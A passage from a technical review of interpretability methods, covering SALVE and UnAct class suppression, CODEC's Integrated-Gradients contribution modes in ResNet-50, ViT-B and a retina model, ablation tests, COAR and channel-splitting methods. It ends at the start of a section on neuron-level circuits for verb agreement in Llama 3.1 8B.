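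SALVE's result is more informative than this because the edit scales the weights of every class. If Flovik had reduced all channels equally, every score would have shrunk in proportion and, biases aside, the predictions would have stayed the same. Since the edited model fails to recognize churches but still recognizes other classes, the channels with large decoder weights must matter more to churches than to the rest. Shuffling the decoder weights among the channels and repeating the edit would test this directly, but Flovik does not report this control.

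Simpler ways of choosing channels than SALVE's may work just as well. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) ranks the channels in ResNet-18's last block by their average activity on images of the class to be removed. It weakens the weights into and out of the top channels, ranks the channels again, and repeats for up to 20 rounds. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 20-class version of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the removed class fell to zero, and accuracy on the remaining classes stayed within 1.15 percentage points of a network retrained without that class. *UnAct* also changes the weights leading into each channel, so the comparison with SALVE is not exact, but the results show that selective suppression does not require a dictionary.

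The network may still be able to tell churches apart, because SALVE changes only the classifier's weights. The 512 channels respond to a church exactly as before, so a new classifier trained on them could presumably recognise it. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) makes the same point about methods that remove classes, several of which work partly by lowering the class's bias. Muizz and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested, including their own, removed the class from the last layer before the classifier.

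### What the absolute value leaves out

Flovik uses |c_j| so that the edit depends on the size of the decoder weight and preserves the signs of the classifier's weights. But this discards the decoder weight's own sign, which is a problem for channel 2 in the worked example. Channel 2 has a decoder weight of −0.3, so a positive loading on the church feature lowers the channel's value. The channel supports the church class, so the feature lowers the church score through it.

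With a loading of 2, the feature adds 1.0, −0.6 and 0.2 to the three channels. Subtracting these amounts would raise channel 2 from 1 to 1.6, and its contribution to the church score by 0.6. SALVE instead shrinks that contribution by 0.3. Subtracting the feature lowers the church score from 2.0 to 1.3, whereas SALVE at α = 1 lowers it to 0.4. SALVE's drop is larger partly because it reduces the contribution of channel 2, even though the feature was already lowering that channel.

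Restoring the sign of c_j would not be enough, because loadings can also be negative. Whether a feature raises or lowers a channel depends on the product of the loading and the decoder weight, and its effect on a class also depends on the sign of the classifier's weight. A fixed edit to the weights cannot account for a loading whose sign varies between images.

An earlier method for image classifiers does keep the sign. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) splits each class's score into components and identifies those that reflect misleading cues. It removes a misleading component's contribution only when that contribution raises the score. The correction therefore varies from image to image, and it applies to components of a score instead of whole channels.

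### A short route from channel to class

SALVE's ranking doesn't use the classifier's weights, but it can still work in the last layer because the edit acts on those weights. Muizz and colleagues also worked further from the output, on hidden neurons in the MLPs of ViT-B/16's last four blocks, but weakening the most active ones left the class almost intact. These neurons write into the residual stream, which a normalisation step rescales before it reaches the classifier, so a very active neuron may contribute little to the class.

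They had more success when they ranked each neuron by its activity multiplied by how much its output weights raise the class score, after allowing for the normalisation. This calculation still leaves out any effect a neuron has through later blocks. Flovik avoids the problem in ViT-B/16 by editing only the classifier applied to the final vector, and leaves deeper layers to future work.

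## CODEC: grouping channels by their contribution to the output

A very active channel may do little for an image classifier's prediction, as Muizz and colleagues found with ViT-B/16. Its output weights may be small, or later layers may stop responding to it above some level. It may also lower the predicted class's score. In a network with ReLUs, activity can't distinguish these cases, because every channel's activation is zero or positive whatever its effect on the output.

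Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, found that a filter's activity can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they took the ten filters that ranked highest on a given measure of importance, removed them one at a time and recorded the drop in the predicted class's score. The correlation between the measure and the drop was 0.07 for activity, 0.92 for activity multiplied by the gradient and 0.79 for conductance, their own measure. They caution that the test favours activity multiplied by the gradient, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient.

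CODEC, short for contribution decomposition, is Melander and colleagues' method of learning modes from contributions. Each mode is a group of channels that tend to raise the output together.

### From an image to one number per channel

CODEC measures contributions to a target, a single number calculated from the network's output. An ImageNet classifier outputs 1,000 class scores, or logits, and contributions to all of them would form a three-dimensional table of images, channels and classes. Melander and colleagues therefore use only the highest logit for each image. If the network correctly classifies a photograph of a panda, for example, they measure contributions to the "panda" logit.

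They calculate the contributions with Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed to explain predictions in terms of pixels. The method compares the image x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It follows the straight line from one to the other:

x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1

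For a hidden channel with value h_j, the contribution to the score y is

C_j = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h_j)(dh_j/dα) dα

The first factor is the score's sensitivity to the channel, and the second is how fast the channel changes as the image fades in. Their product is the change in the score that passes through the channel at that moment, and the integral adds up these changes.

Suppose the input is the brightness of a single pixel, which goes from 0 to 2. Channel 1 rises steadily from 0 to 4. Channel 2 stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 1 and then rises to 1. The score rises one for one with channel 1 until that channel reaches 3, and further increases in channel 1 have no effect. The score also falls by 0.5 for each unit of channel 2, so it ends at 2.5.

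| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final value | 4 | 1 | |
| Gradient at the final input | 0 | −0.5 | |
| Value × gradient | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, exact | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, ten steps | 2.8 | −0.5 | 2.3 |

Multiplying value by gradient assigns channel 1 a contribution of zero, even though it produced almost all of the score, because the gradient is zero by the time the image is complete. Integrated Gradients assigns it 3. Both methods show that channel 2 is active but lowers the score.

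The exact contributions add up to the change in the score from the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

C₁ + C₂ + … = y(x) − y(x′)

This holds for any layer that carries everything the output depends on, but not for the MLP in a transformer block, because the residual stream carries information around it. Melander and colleagues say the contributions add up to the score itself, which is true only if the baseline's score is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, but the highest logit for a black image may not be close to zero.

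A program replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are enough to get within 5%, and advise checking that the contributions add up. Melander and colleagues use ten, which leaves the total 8% too low in the example. Ten steps may still be enough to rank channels. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) compared contributions with the effects of ablation in a small digit classifier. Going from 10 steps to 100 changed the average error by less than 0.2%.

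Shrikumar and colleagues also proved that conductance equals C_j. Their formula needs only one backward pass per step, whereas Dhamdhere and colleagues had found conductance so slow to compute that they stopped at 100 images. Without a faster method like this, CODEC could hardly cover a whole dataset.

In a convolutional layer, a channel has a separate contribution at each position in its map. CODEC adds these together and sets negative totals to zero:

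c_j = max(0, sum of C_j over all positions)

This gives one number per channel for each image.

### Learning and reading the modes

Melander and colleagues applied this to ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier with 16 blocks of layers, using all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. This gives a table of channels by images for each block. They trained an SAE to reconstruct each image's list of contributions, and the columns of the SAE's dictionary are the modes. The dictionary has three times as many modes as the block has channels. Its entries can't be negative, and a small penalty on them discourages modes that spread over many channels.

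The loadings are unusual in that a mode is practically either on or off. A sigmoid squeezes the encoder's outputs into the range from 0 to 1, and a threshold then sets everything below 0.9 to zero, so any nonzero loading is between 0.9 and 1.

This makes a mode fairly easy to read. If its entries for three channels are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, whenever the mode is on it accounts for about 0.5 units of the first channel's contribution to the score and 0.2 units of the second's. The entries are in units of the score, so they can be compared between channels, unlike ordinary decoder weights.

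The modes have no labels at this stage. To find one for "panda", the team correlates each mode's loadings over the 50,000 images with a list that has a 1 for each panda image and a 0 for each other image. They choose the mode with the highest correlation, and its largest entries identify the channels to test.

CODEC can also map a mode back onto an image. It multiplies each pixel's value by the score's sensitivity to that pixel, counting only the paths through the mode's top channels. In layer 7, the maps for two modes that correlate strongly with "violin" highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands in images of several classes. A mode chosen for a class may therefore represent a material or a part that the class shares with others. To save time, CODEC computes the maps as if the whole network were linear, so they only approximate the contributions from which the SAE learned the modes.

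### Contribution modes compared with activation modes

The team trained a second set of SAEs on the channels' activations. The two sets reconstructed their data about equally well, with an average R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.85 for contributions and 0.84 for activations. The fit was somewhat worse with the standard threshold of 0.9 than with 0.5.

Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer, and their sparsity increased with depth. Melander and colleagues measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which is 0 if all channels have equal values and 1 if only one channel is active. They conclude that only a small subset of channels matters for each decision. But part of the difference may arise because contributions are activations multiplied by sensitivities, and multiplying two uneven lists of numbers usually gives a more uneven one. Shuffling the sensitivities among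 the channels would show how much sparsity to expect from multiplication alone.

In early layers, channels that strongly raised the score at some positions also tended to lower it strongly at others. This tendency was much weaker in later layers. The team suggests that early channels detect edges and textures, which are correlated across an image, and that the network uses opposing contributions to remove those correlations. Analysing activations would miss this pattern, because a ReLU never outputs negative values.

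The most relevant finding for tracing is that contribution modes correlated better with ImageNet classes than activation modes did, especially in intermediate layers. They also correlated better than individual channels. The team counts a mode as related to a class if their correlation is above 0.2, which is less demanding than it may sound when loadings are all-or-nothing. Each class has 50 of the 50,000 images, so a mode would have a correlation of about 0.2 if it were active for all 50 panda images and 1,200 others, or for only two panda images.

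Melander and colleagues emphasise that the SAE never sees class labels, but the contributions already depend on the class the network predicts, because the target is that class's logit. When the network classifies an image as a panda, every gradient measures the sensitivity of the panda logit, even in an early layer where the activity itself carries little information about pandas. Since ResNet-50 usually predicts the right class, some of the extra correlation with classes comes from the choice of target. Repeating the comparison with a target that isn't tied to one class, such as the entropy of the output, which measures the network's uncertainty, could show how much.

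In the token features and attention layers of the vision transformer ViT-B, activation modes correlated better with classes than contribution modes did, but ablation still worked better on the channels from contribution modes. Class correlation therefore seems a less reliable guide to what drives the output.

### What the contributions leave out

The decision depends on how the top logit compares with the others, so a channel's contribution to the top logit doesn't fully measure its contribution to the decision. A channel that raises all 1,000 logits equally has a positive contribution but doesn't affect which class wins, while one that suppresses the runner-up might decide the outcome and have no contribution at all. Shrikumar and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting each neuron's average contribution over all the classes. Melander and colleagues tried a contrastive target, the difference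 between the top two logits. It gave similarly sparse contributions, and the SAEs reconstructed them with an R² above 0.85 in the four layers tested. This suggests that the method can handle other targets, but similar sparsity doesn't mean that the same channels contribute most.

The baseline matters because contributions measure a change from it. With a black image as the baseline, the black parts of a spider don't change along the path, so all the contributions come from the lighter pixels around them. A gray or noisy baseline would divide the contributions differently. Sundararajan and colleagues accept noise as an alternative to black, but think black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

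Summing a channel's contributions across positions loses information about where the channel raises the score and where it lowers it. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, had a good reason to sum when they applied this kind of attribution to a model of the retina. Some of their stimuli were flashes that filled the whole visual field, so a channel had the same filter response at every position, and they could reduce 10,368 attributions to eight. Photographs are not uniform, so contributions can cancel. If a channel adds 5.2 to the score through the animal and subtracts 5.0 through the background, CODEC records 0.2. Such cancellation should be most common in early layers, where positive and negative contributions tend to go together. For ViT-B, CODEC separated the signs before summing, which would have recorded the same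 channel as 5.2.

Setting negative totals to zero also removes every channel that opposes the prediction overall. CODEC can measure such channels, but the published modes describe only the channels that support the prediction. Zeroing the totals also breaks completeness. In the brightness example, the remaining contribution is 3, but the score is 2.5. Melander and colleagues note that future work could include negative contributions.

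Even complete contributions don't predict the effect of removing a few channels. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the contributions of a layer's neurons add up to the effect of resetting all of them to their baseline values, but that this doesn't hold when only some are reset. For instance, if two channels can each raise the score to its maximum, Integrated Gradients splits the credit between them, even though removing only one doesn't change the score.

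Finally, the team uses the labels again to choose a mode for each class. From hundreds or thousands of modes, it picks the one that correlates best with the class, using the same images that trained the SAE, with only 50 images per class. Some of the highest correlations are therefore probably partly due to chance, which would be easy to check on new images. Choosing by class also misses any mode that represents something ImageNet has no label for. The team did find modes for dogs in general by combining the labels of all the dog breeds, but this still requires someone to name the category first.

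### Stability across random seeds

A channel list is less useful if retraining the SAE would produce a different one. Melander and colleagues retrained SAEs on four layers of ResNet-50 with different random seeds and report almost identical results. However, they compared combined modes for each class, not individual modes. They added together all the modes with a correlation above 0.2, or took the single best mode if none was above 0.2.

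Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared individual features of language models and got a very different result. They paired each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in another, and counted it as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for an MLP in Pythia 160M, using SAEs with about 33,000 features, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, using SAEs with about 131,000. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret.

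These results are compatible. Suppose one SAE learns two panda modes over four channels, (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2), and another learns (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 2). No mode in the first SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any mode in the second, so the SAEs have nothing in common by Paulo and Belrose's standard. But both pairs of modes add up to (2, 2, 2, 2), so they are identical by Melander and colleagues' measure.

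Something similar seems to happen in language models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that individual unstable features differ between runs but together span much the same directions. Barez and colleagues likewise report that broad clusters of features may be more consistent than their members. CODEC's modes plausibly behave the same way. When the team enlarged the dictionary, more modes correlated with classes, but the sums correlated about as well as before, so the extra modes were largely redundant.

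CODEC's individual modes could still be more stable than the features of those language models, because Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller SAEs, and CODEC's SAEs have at most a few thousand modes. A one-to-one comparison would settle this. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an SAE is identifiable only if independent training runs are guaranteed to give approximately the same features and loadings, apart from their order and sign.

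The stability of the sums may also have little to do with the SAE. Averaging the contributions over all panda images ranks the channels for "panda" without any training, so the ranking doesn't depend on a random seed. The best single panda mode had a correlation of 0.6 with this average. If the summed modes are close to the class average, they will be stable for the same reason the average is. The dictionary would then be more useful for dividing a class into parts, such as wood and hands for a violin, than for finding the class's channels, but summing the modes hides whether those parts are stable.

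### Modes in a model of the retina

CODEC's approach to contributions comes from neuroscience, and the team also applied it to a network that predicts how ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, respond to natural scenes. The network has three layers, with eight channels in each of the first two. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues chose eight for this type of model because it was the smallest number that gave near-best predictions of recordings from salamander retinas (*Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, 2023). They think of each channel as a type of interneuron, a cell that passes signals within the retina.

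The target here is surprisal, −log₂ P, where P is the probability of the ganglion cells' combined response. A positive contribution makes the response more unexpected. Different modes drove the cells at different times, and grouping the cells by which modes drove them produced much the same groups in both layers. The visual pattern a cell was most sensitive to also changed with the combination of active modes.

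With only eight channels, it is easy to see which ones a mode involves. It is harder to tell whether a real retina works the same way, but there is some evidence that the model's channels resemble real cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the channels with 43 interneurons recorded in other retinas. The channel that best matched a recorded cell was about as similar to it as the best match among the other recorded cells. The researchers don't claim that each layer of the model corresponds to a particular class of cell.

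Researchers can also infer different mechanisms from similar models. When one flash is left out of a regular series, ganglion cells fire a burst at the time it was due. Tanaka and colleagues traced this burst to one channel that responds to darkening and two that respond to brightening, while Maheswaranathan and colleagues traced it to two that respond to darkening and one that responds to brightening. Melander and colleagues therefore present their modes as hypotheses to test in the retina.

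### Computing cost and language models

Computing the contributions is the slowest part of CODEC. On one NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPU, ten-step Integrated Gradients took about 4.1 hours to process 50,000 images for all 16 blocks of ResNet-50, or 0.29 seconds per image. A simpler method, which multiplies activity by a normalised gradient, took 1.3 hours. Training an SAE on the contributions took 3 to 7 minutes per layer.

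The team also timed the calculation on Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.44 billion parameters, using several older GPUs. A 128-token text took about 8 seconds with Integrated Gradients and 0.7 seconds with the simpler method. They project that a 4,096-token text would take only about 11 seconds and 1 second, respectively. At those rates, computing contributions for 8 billion tokens, the amount used for Anthropic's 2023 SAEs, would take about 250 days with Integrated Gradients and 23 days with the simpler method. Faster hardware would reduce these times, and an attribution method that needs less compute, such as RelP, might too.

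These timings show that the calculation is feasible for a language model, but the team did not train an SAE on the contributions. CODEC therefore has no modes for a language model yet, and no channels to ablate. The test used the entropy of the output as its target, so a positive contribution means that a channel makes the model less certain. Finding the channels behind a concept would require a different target, such as the logit of a related word.

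Applying CODEC to a language model would also require deciding what to sum over. In ViT-B, the team summed over image patches as if they were positions in a convolutional map, and they suspect this suits transformers less well. In text, the same neuron may help with one word and hinder another, so summing over all the tokens could hide much of what it does.

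## Testing CODEC's channels by removing them and by keeping only them

Melander and colleagues used ablation and preservation to test the channels that CODEC identifies. For a given class, they ranked a block's channels by their weight in the mode best correlated with that class. For ablation, they removed a percentage of the channels from the top of the ranking. For preservation, they kept only those channels. At each percentage, they measured accuracy on images of the target class and of one other class chosen at random, and divided both by the intact network's accuracy.

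### Results in ResNet-50

The team combined the two modes most correlated with the class "black widow" (the spider). Removing 2% of the salient channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. If the percentage refers to all the channels in a block, that is about 10 channels in a block of 512, or 41 in a block of 2,048. When the team kept only the selected channels, the network could classify black widows accurately but not other classes.

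The team repeated the tests across all 1,000 classes, this time comparing contribution modes with modes learned from activations. The contribution modes better identified both necessary and sufficient channels, and eliminating accuracy on the target class required removing fewer of their channels.

To compare blocks, the team reduced each pair of accuracy curves to one number, the area between them divided by the area under the curve for the other class:

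score = (target area − other area) / other area

In an ablation test, a more negative score means more selective damage. But quite different results can get the same score, as in this invented example of two channel lists:

| | 0% removed | 25% removed | 50% removed | Area, as average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1, target class | 100 | 20 | 0 | 35 |
| List 1, other class | 100 | 80 | 40 | 75 |
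| List 2, target class | 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| List 2, other class | 100 | 57 | 0 | 53.5 |

Both lists score −0.53, although removing channels according to the second list destroys performance on both classes by the time half the channels are gone. The score divides by the other class's area, so a given gap looks larger when performance on that class has also fallen.

Ablation became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7. Melander and colleagues suggest that the network may start to represent meaning differently at this depth. The architecture also changes there, if the blocks are numbered from 0 to 15, as in another of the team's comparisons. Block 7 would then start a new stage of ResNet-50, with twice as many channels (1,024) and each channel's map half as wide and half as high. The same percentage therefore removes twice as many channels, and summing over positions discards less detail.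 The architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because similar changes occur at blocks 3 and 13, where the team mentions no such jump.

The SAE's training settings had little effect on the results. Selectivity was similar across different dictionary sizes, thresholds, sparsity penalties, random seeds and encoder sizes, and was higher in deeper blocks each time. This check used ten trials with random pairs of classes and measured accuracy after removing 25% and 50% of the channels. Because those cuts are large, the check provides little evidence about whether the top 2% of channels would stay the same.

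The preservation results are weaker evidence than they look. The team kept channels that raise the black widow score, and a network with only those channels might label almost any image "black widow". It would then label black widows correctly without being able to distinguish them from anything else. Counting how many other images the reduced network labels as black widows would show whether this happens.

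A test on dogs may avoid this problem. The team added up all the modes that had a correlation above 0.2 with dog images of any breed. Removing the top channels of this combined mode in blocks 12 to 15 eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs, with little effect on other classes. Keeping only those channels preserved accuracy on dogs and reduced it to near zero on other classes. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so if accuracy means naming the right breed, the channels that were kept must still distinguish between breeds.

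### Results in a vision transformer

The team also ran ablation tests on ViT-B at three places in each of its 12 blocks: the 768 coordinates of the residual stream at the end of the block ("token features"), the 3,072 hidden neurons of the MLP, and the 768 outputs of the attention heads before the block mixes the heads together.

These tests were fairly small. At each layer, the team ran six trials, each with ten random target classes, another random class for each target, and ten images per class. The six trials covered at most 60 of the 1,000 classes as targets, and a single image could change a class's accuracy by ten percentage points. The team removed between 1% and 99% of the channels and compared the areas under the two curves.

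| Layer type | Channels from contribution modes | Channels from activation modes |
|---|---|---|
| Token features | Selective, and mostly more so with depth | Little selectivity, and more damage to other classes than to the target in the deeper half |
| MLP neurons | Selective in later blocks up to block 10, but not in the last blocks | Less selective before block 10, similar there, and not selective in the last blocks |
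| Attention outputs | Slightly selective in the deepest blocks | Close to no selectivity throughout |

The effects are small for MLPs and attention because removing a whole MLP or attention layer from one block lowers the network's performance by only about 10%. The residual stream still carries the output of earlier blocks past the missing layer, and the other blocks keep working. Melander and colleagues therefore treat −0.1 as the largest possible difference between the two areas. Contribution modes came close to this in the MLP of block 10 and reached about half of it in the last few attention layers.

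That limit is only approximate, because removing part of a layer can do more damage than removing all of it. Suppose one channel adds 3 to the target's score and another subtracts 2. Removing both lowers the score by 1, but removing only the first lowers it by 3. CODEC ranks channels by their positive contributions, so it would pick the first for removal and leave the second in place.

In the last MLPs, ablation had almost no selective effect even though the modes still correlated well with classes. The team suggests that by this depth the components that matter most may have moved into the residual stream. The remaining MLP activity would then represent the class clearly but contribute little to the answer.

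### Channels that respond to a class but work against it

In the deeper half of ViT-B, the activation modes for token features correlated well with their classes, but removing their channels hurt other classes more than the target class. This can happen if a channel is active on a class but lowers that class's score. Suppose a channel has a value of 2 on pandas and 1 on buses, with output weights of −0.5 to "panda" and 0.5 to "bus". Removing it raises the panda score by 1 on a picture of a panda, which makes pandas easier to recognise, but lowers the bus score by 0.5 on a picture of a bus, which makes buses harder to recognise.

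Melander and colleagues compare such channels to inhibitory neurons, which can carry information about a visual feature while suppressing responses to it. They suggest the network may use inhibition for similar purposes, such as controlling the overall strength of a response.

The way the team computed the activation modes might also explain some of this. The team summed activations over all tokens, but ViT-B's classifier uses only the token that represents the whole image, so after the last block the vectors for the image patches can no longer affect the output. The activation modes there would therefore mostly describe vectors that the classifier never uses. Contributions avoid this problem because the gradient for those vectors is zero.

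The SAE may have put activations at a further disadvantage. The team kept the default settings from ResNet-50, where activations and dictionary entries are never negative. Values in a transformer's residual stream are often negative, and a dictionary with only nonnegative entries and loadings can't reproduce them. If the team kept that constraint, the activation modes would have missed much of the activity. Measuring whether the target's score rises after the ablation would help distinguish inhibition from these explanations.

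### The test images and a missing baseline

Melander and colleagues drew their test images from the same 50 per class that they had used to train the SAEs and choose the modes, so the reported effects could be too large. The activation modes had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two methods is more trustworthy than the size of either effect. They would avoid the problem if they trained the SAE and chose the mode on half of each class's images, then tested the mode on the other half.

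The tests also can't separate the benefit of using contributions from that of using a dictionary, because both methods used a dictionary. The obvious baseline would rank channels by their average contribution over a class's images, which needs no dictionary, but the team did not ablate the channels this ranking picks out.

Other research suggests that ranking channels without a dictionary could work well. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced COAR, which estimates each filter's importance from ablations. For each image, they set a random 5% of ResNet-50's 22,720 convolutional filters to zero and recorded the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. They did this for 100,000 random sets of filters, then fit a linear regression that predicts the margin based on which filters were zeroed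 and gives every filter a score.

To make the network forget a class, they look for filters whose scores are higher on images of that class than on reference images from other classes. They rank the filters by this difference divided by its standard error, as in a t-test. Removing the top eight filters lowered accuracy on "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20%. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, and no other class had a significant drop. The edit also worked on sketches and other altered versions of ImageNet images.

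The comparison with CODEC is indirect because Shah and colleagues chose filters from the whole network and targeted a different class. But the reference images are a useful addition because they lower the rank of any channel that helps every class, and CODEC could still rank such a channel highly.

### Does a contribution predict ablation by definition?

Contributions have a built-in advantage over activations in any ablation test. In a linear network, setting a channel to zero lowers the score by exactly the channel's value times the gradient, which is also the simplest formula for the channel's contribution. Melander and colleagues show that all three attribution methods they analyse give the same answer in this case.

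ResNet-50 is in fact linear after its last block. It averages each channel over the image and takes a weighted sum of the averages. If h_j is the average for channel j, h′_j is the average on the baseline image and w_j is the weight to the target class, then

contribution of channel j = w_j (h_j − h′_j)

drop in the score when channel j is zero = w_j h_j

The two differ only by what the channel supplies on the baseline image. Activation leaves out w_j, so it should rank this block's channels less well than contribution does. The results from earlier blocks are more informative because more nonlinear layers follow those blocks. The damage to other classes is informative in any block, because the contributions measure only effects on the predicted class's score.

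The advantage may also disappear when many channels are removed at once. Shah and colleagues tested how well several kinds of score predict the effect of removing new random sets of filters. In ResNet-50, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual changes in the margin. The best alternative, adding up the measured effects of removing each filter alone, reached only 0.34. Conductance, which is mathematically the same as CODEC's contribution, had a low correlation in ResNet-50 and in the other two image models they tested. Gradient-based scores had looked far better in the earlier test by Dhamdhere and colleagues, but that test removed one filter at a time.

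CODEC's contributions may still be good guides to its own ablations, because the two experiments differ. Shah and colleagues removed 1,136 random filters from across ResNet-50, whereas Melander and colleagues removed the top-ranked channels from a single block. The interventions differ too. Setting a filter's weights to zero in ResNet-50 makes its channel constant rather than zero, because of the normalisation step that follows. Still, even the measured effects of single ablations add up badly, so a good result from removing a group of channels is not guaranteed by definition.

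### A channel for digital clocks and cauliflowers

Even with a perfect ranking, removing the top channels for one class can harm the recognition of other classes that use the same channels. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 is important for recognising both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

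A channel's relevance is its activation times the gradient, summed over the image. A channel counts as relevant to a class if, in over 75% of the class's training images, it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total relevance to the class's score. The layer has 2,048 channels, so 3% is about 60 times an even share.

A channel can be relevant to two classes without being polysemantic, for example if it detects fur and the classes are two breeds of dog. Hesse and colleagues therefore calculate, for each class, the average relevance of every channel in the previous layer to the channel in question. If the two lists of averages are similar, the channel probably detects something the classes share. For channel 1660, the lists for clocks and cauliflowers had a cosine similarity of 0.47, below the cut-off of 0.5, so the researchers classed it as polysemantic. They chose the cut-off by hand, after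 checking that nearly all pairs of classes below it had very different meanings in WordNet, a database of word relations.

A mode for "digital clock" could reasonably give channel 1660 a large weight. But if the channel were removed, the network would also lose some of its evidence for cauliflowers, no matter how well the mode had identified the clock's channels.

Melander and colleagues' comparison with a random other class would probably miss damage to one or two related classes. If an ablation aimed at clocks destroyed all accuracy on cauliflowers and left the other 998 classes intact, the average loss over the 999 non-target classes would be only 0.1%. A random comparison class is a good check for general damage, but finding such narrow damage requires results for every class, like those Shah and colleagues compared for the chain-link fence.

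### Splitting a shared channel

Hesse and colleagues split channel 1660 instead of removing it. They make three copies of the channel, each with only some of the original's connections to the previous layer. The first copy loses the inputs that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the second loses those that matter mainly for clocks. Both copies keep the inputs that belong to neither class in particular, so a third, "residual" copy has only these inputs, and the network subtracts it from the sum of the other two.

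Suppose the channel has three inputs, P, Q and R, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.5. A clock gives them the values 3, 0 and 1, and a cauliflower gives them 0, 3 and 1:

| | Inputs kept | Value on a clock | Value on a cauliflower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original channel | P, Q, R | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Clock copy | P, R | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Cauliflower copy | Q, R | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Residual copy (subtracted) | R | 0.5 | 0.5 |
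| Sum | | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The split leaves the network's output unchanged, but it lets a researcher remove the clock copy alone. Doing so lowers the total from 3.5 to 0 on the clock and only from 3.5 to 3.0 on the cauliflower, whereas removing the original channel lowers both totals to 0.

The split worked about as intended in ResNet-50. Across all channels that met the definition of polysemantic, the copy for the first class had 114% of the original channel's activation on images of that class, while the copy for the second class had −9%. On images of the second class, the figures were −21% and 125%. The residual copy stayed close to zero. These are averages over the images in which the channel was relevant to the class, which made up at least 75% of the total. Hesse and colleagues made the split with ImageNet's training images and tested it on the validation images, so this test avoids the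 overlap problem in the CODEC tests.

The separation was not perfect. When the researchers generated an image to activate the clock copy as strongly as possible, faint cauliflower patterns remained, perhaps because the copies still share some inputs. The method also needs class labels and splits a channel between only two concepts at a time. The researchers measured activations but not the damage from removing one copy, so they did not test whether splitting makes ablation more selective.

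A follow-up by some of the same researchers did test this. DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, needs no labels. It takes the image patches or positions that activate a channel most, calculates how much each input from the previous layer contributed to each activation, and groups the activations with similar patterns of contributions. Each group becomes a "subunit" with its own share of the channel's input weights. DUNE divides the weights of shared inputs among the subunits, so it doesn't need a residual copy. In the example, each subunit would get half of R's weight, giving it a value of 3.25 on its own class and 0.25 on the other.

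In one layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer with 768 channels per token, DUNE split 673 channels into two or more subunits. The images that most strongly activated a subunit had more in common than those that most strongly activated the original channel. Splitting the weights at random did substantially worse, so having more units does not fully explain the improvement.

For the ablation test, Bağcı and colleagues used LLaVA-OneVision, a model that can describe images. To remove a cake from a caption, for example, they asked the model whether the image contained a cake. They then used activation times gradient to find the subunits that pushed its answer towards "Yes" rather than "No", and suppressed those subunits while the model described the image. They did this for 37 kinds of object, with 80 images of each. At several levels of removal, suppressing subunits preserved more of the other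 objects in the caption than suppressing the original neurons or SAE features.

This supports the idea that whole channels are too coarse a target, but the edits were still far from precise. The researchers scored each setting out of 100 by multiplying the share of target objects removed by the share of other objects retained. Setting the subunits to zero scored best, at 38.9, which is about the same as removing 62% of the targets and keeping 62% of everything else. The true retention may be somewhat higher, because the researchers matched whole words and could count an object as lost when the new caption used a synonym. DUNE also splits each neuron separately, so subunits for the same concept can be spread across many neurons, and an edit has to include enough of them.

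## Tracing behaviour to neurons without a dictionary

Most of the methods so far learn a dictionary and then look for the channels behind a feature, but finding the neurons that produce a behaviour may not require a dictionary. Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann argue this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where about 200 MLP neurons were enough to explain how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject.

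An earlier study, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), had suggested the opposite. It looked for circuits, which are small sets of connected units that together produce a behaviour. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, fewer than 100 units of an SAE-based circuit explained most of the model's performance on verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Arora's team reused this task and much of the code, but changed what counts as a neuron and how to score it.

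### Scoring a circuit

The task has four kinds of unfinished sentence, each paired with one that needs the other form of the verb:

| Sentence | Next verb | Paired sentence | Next verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
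| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

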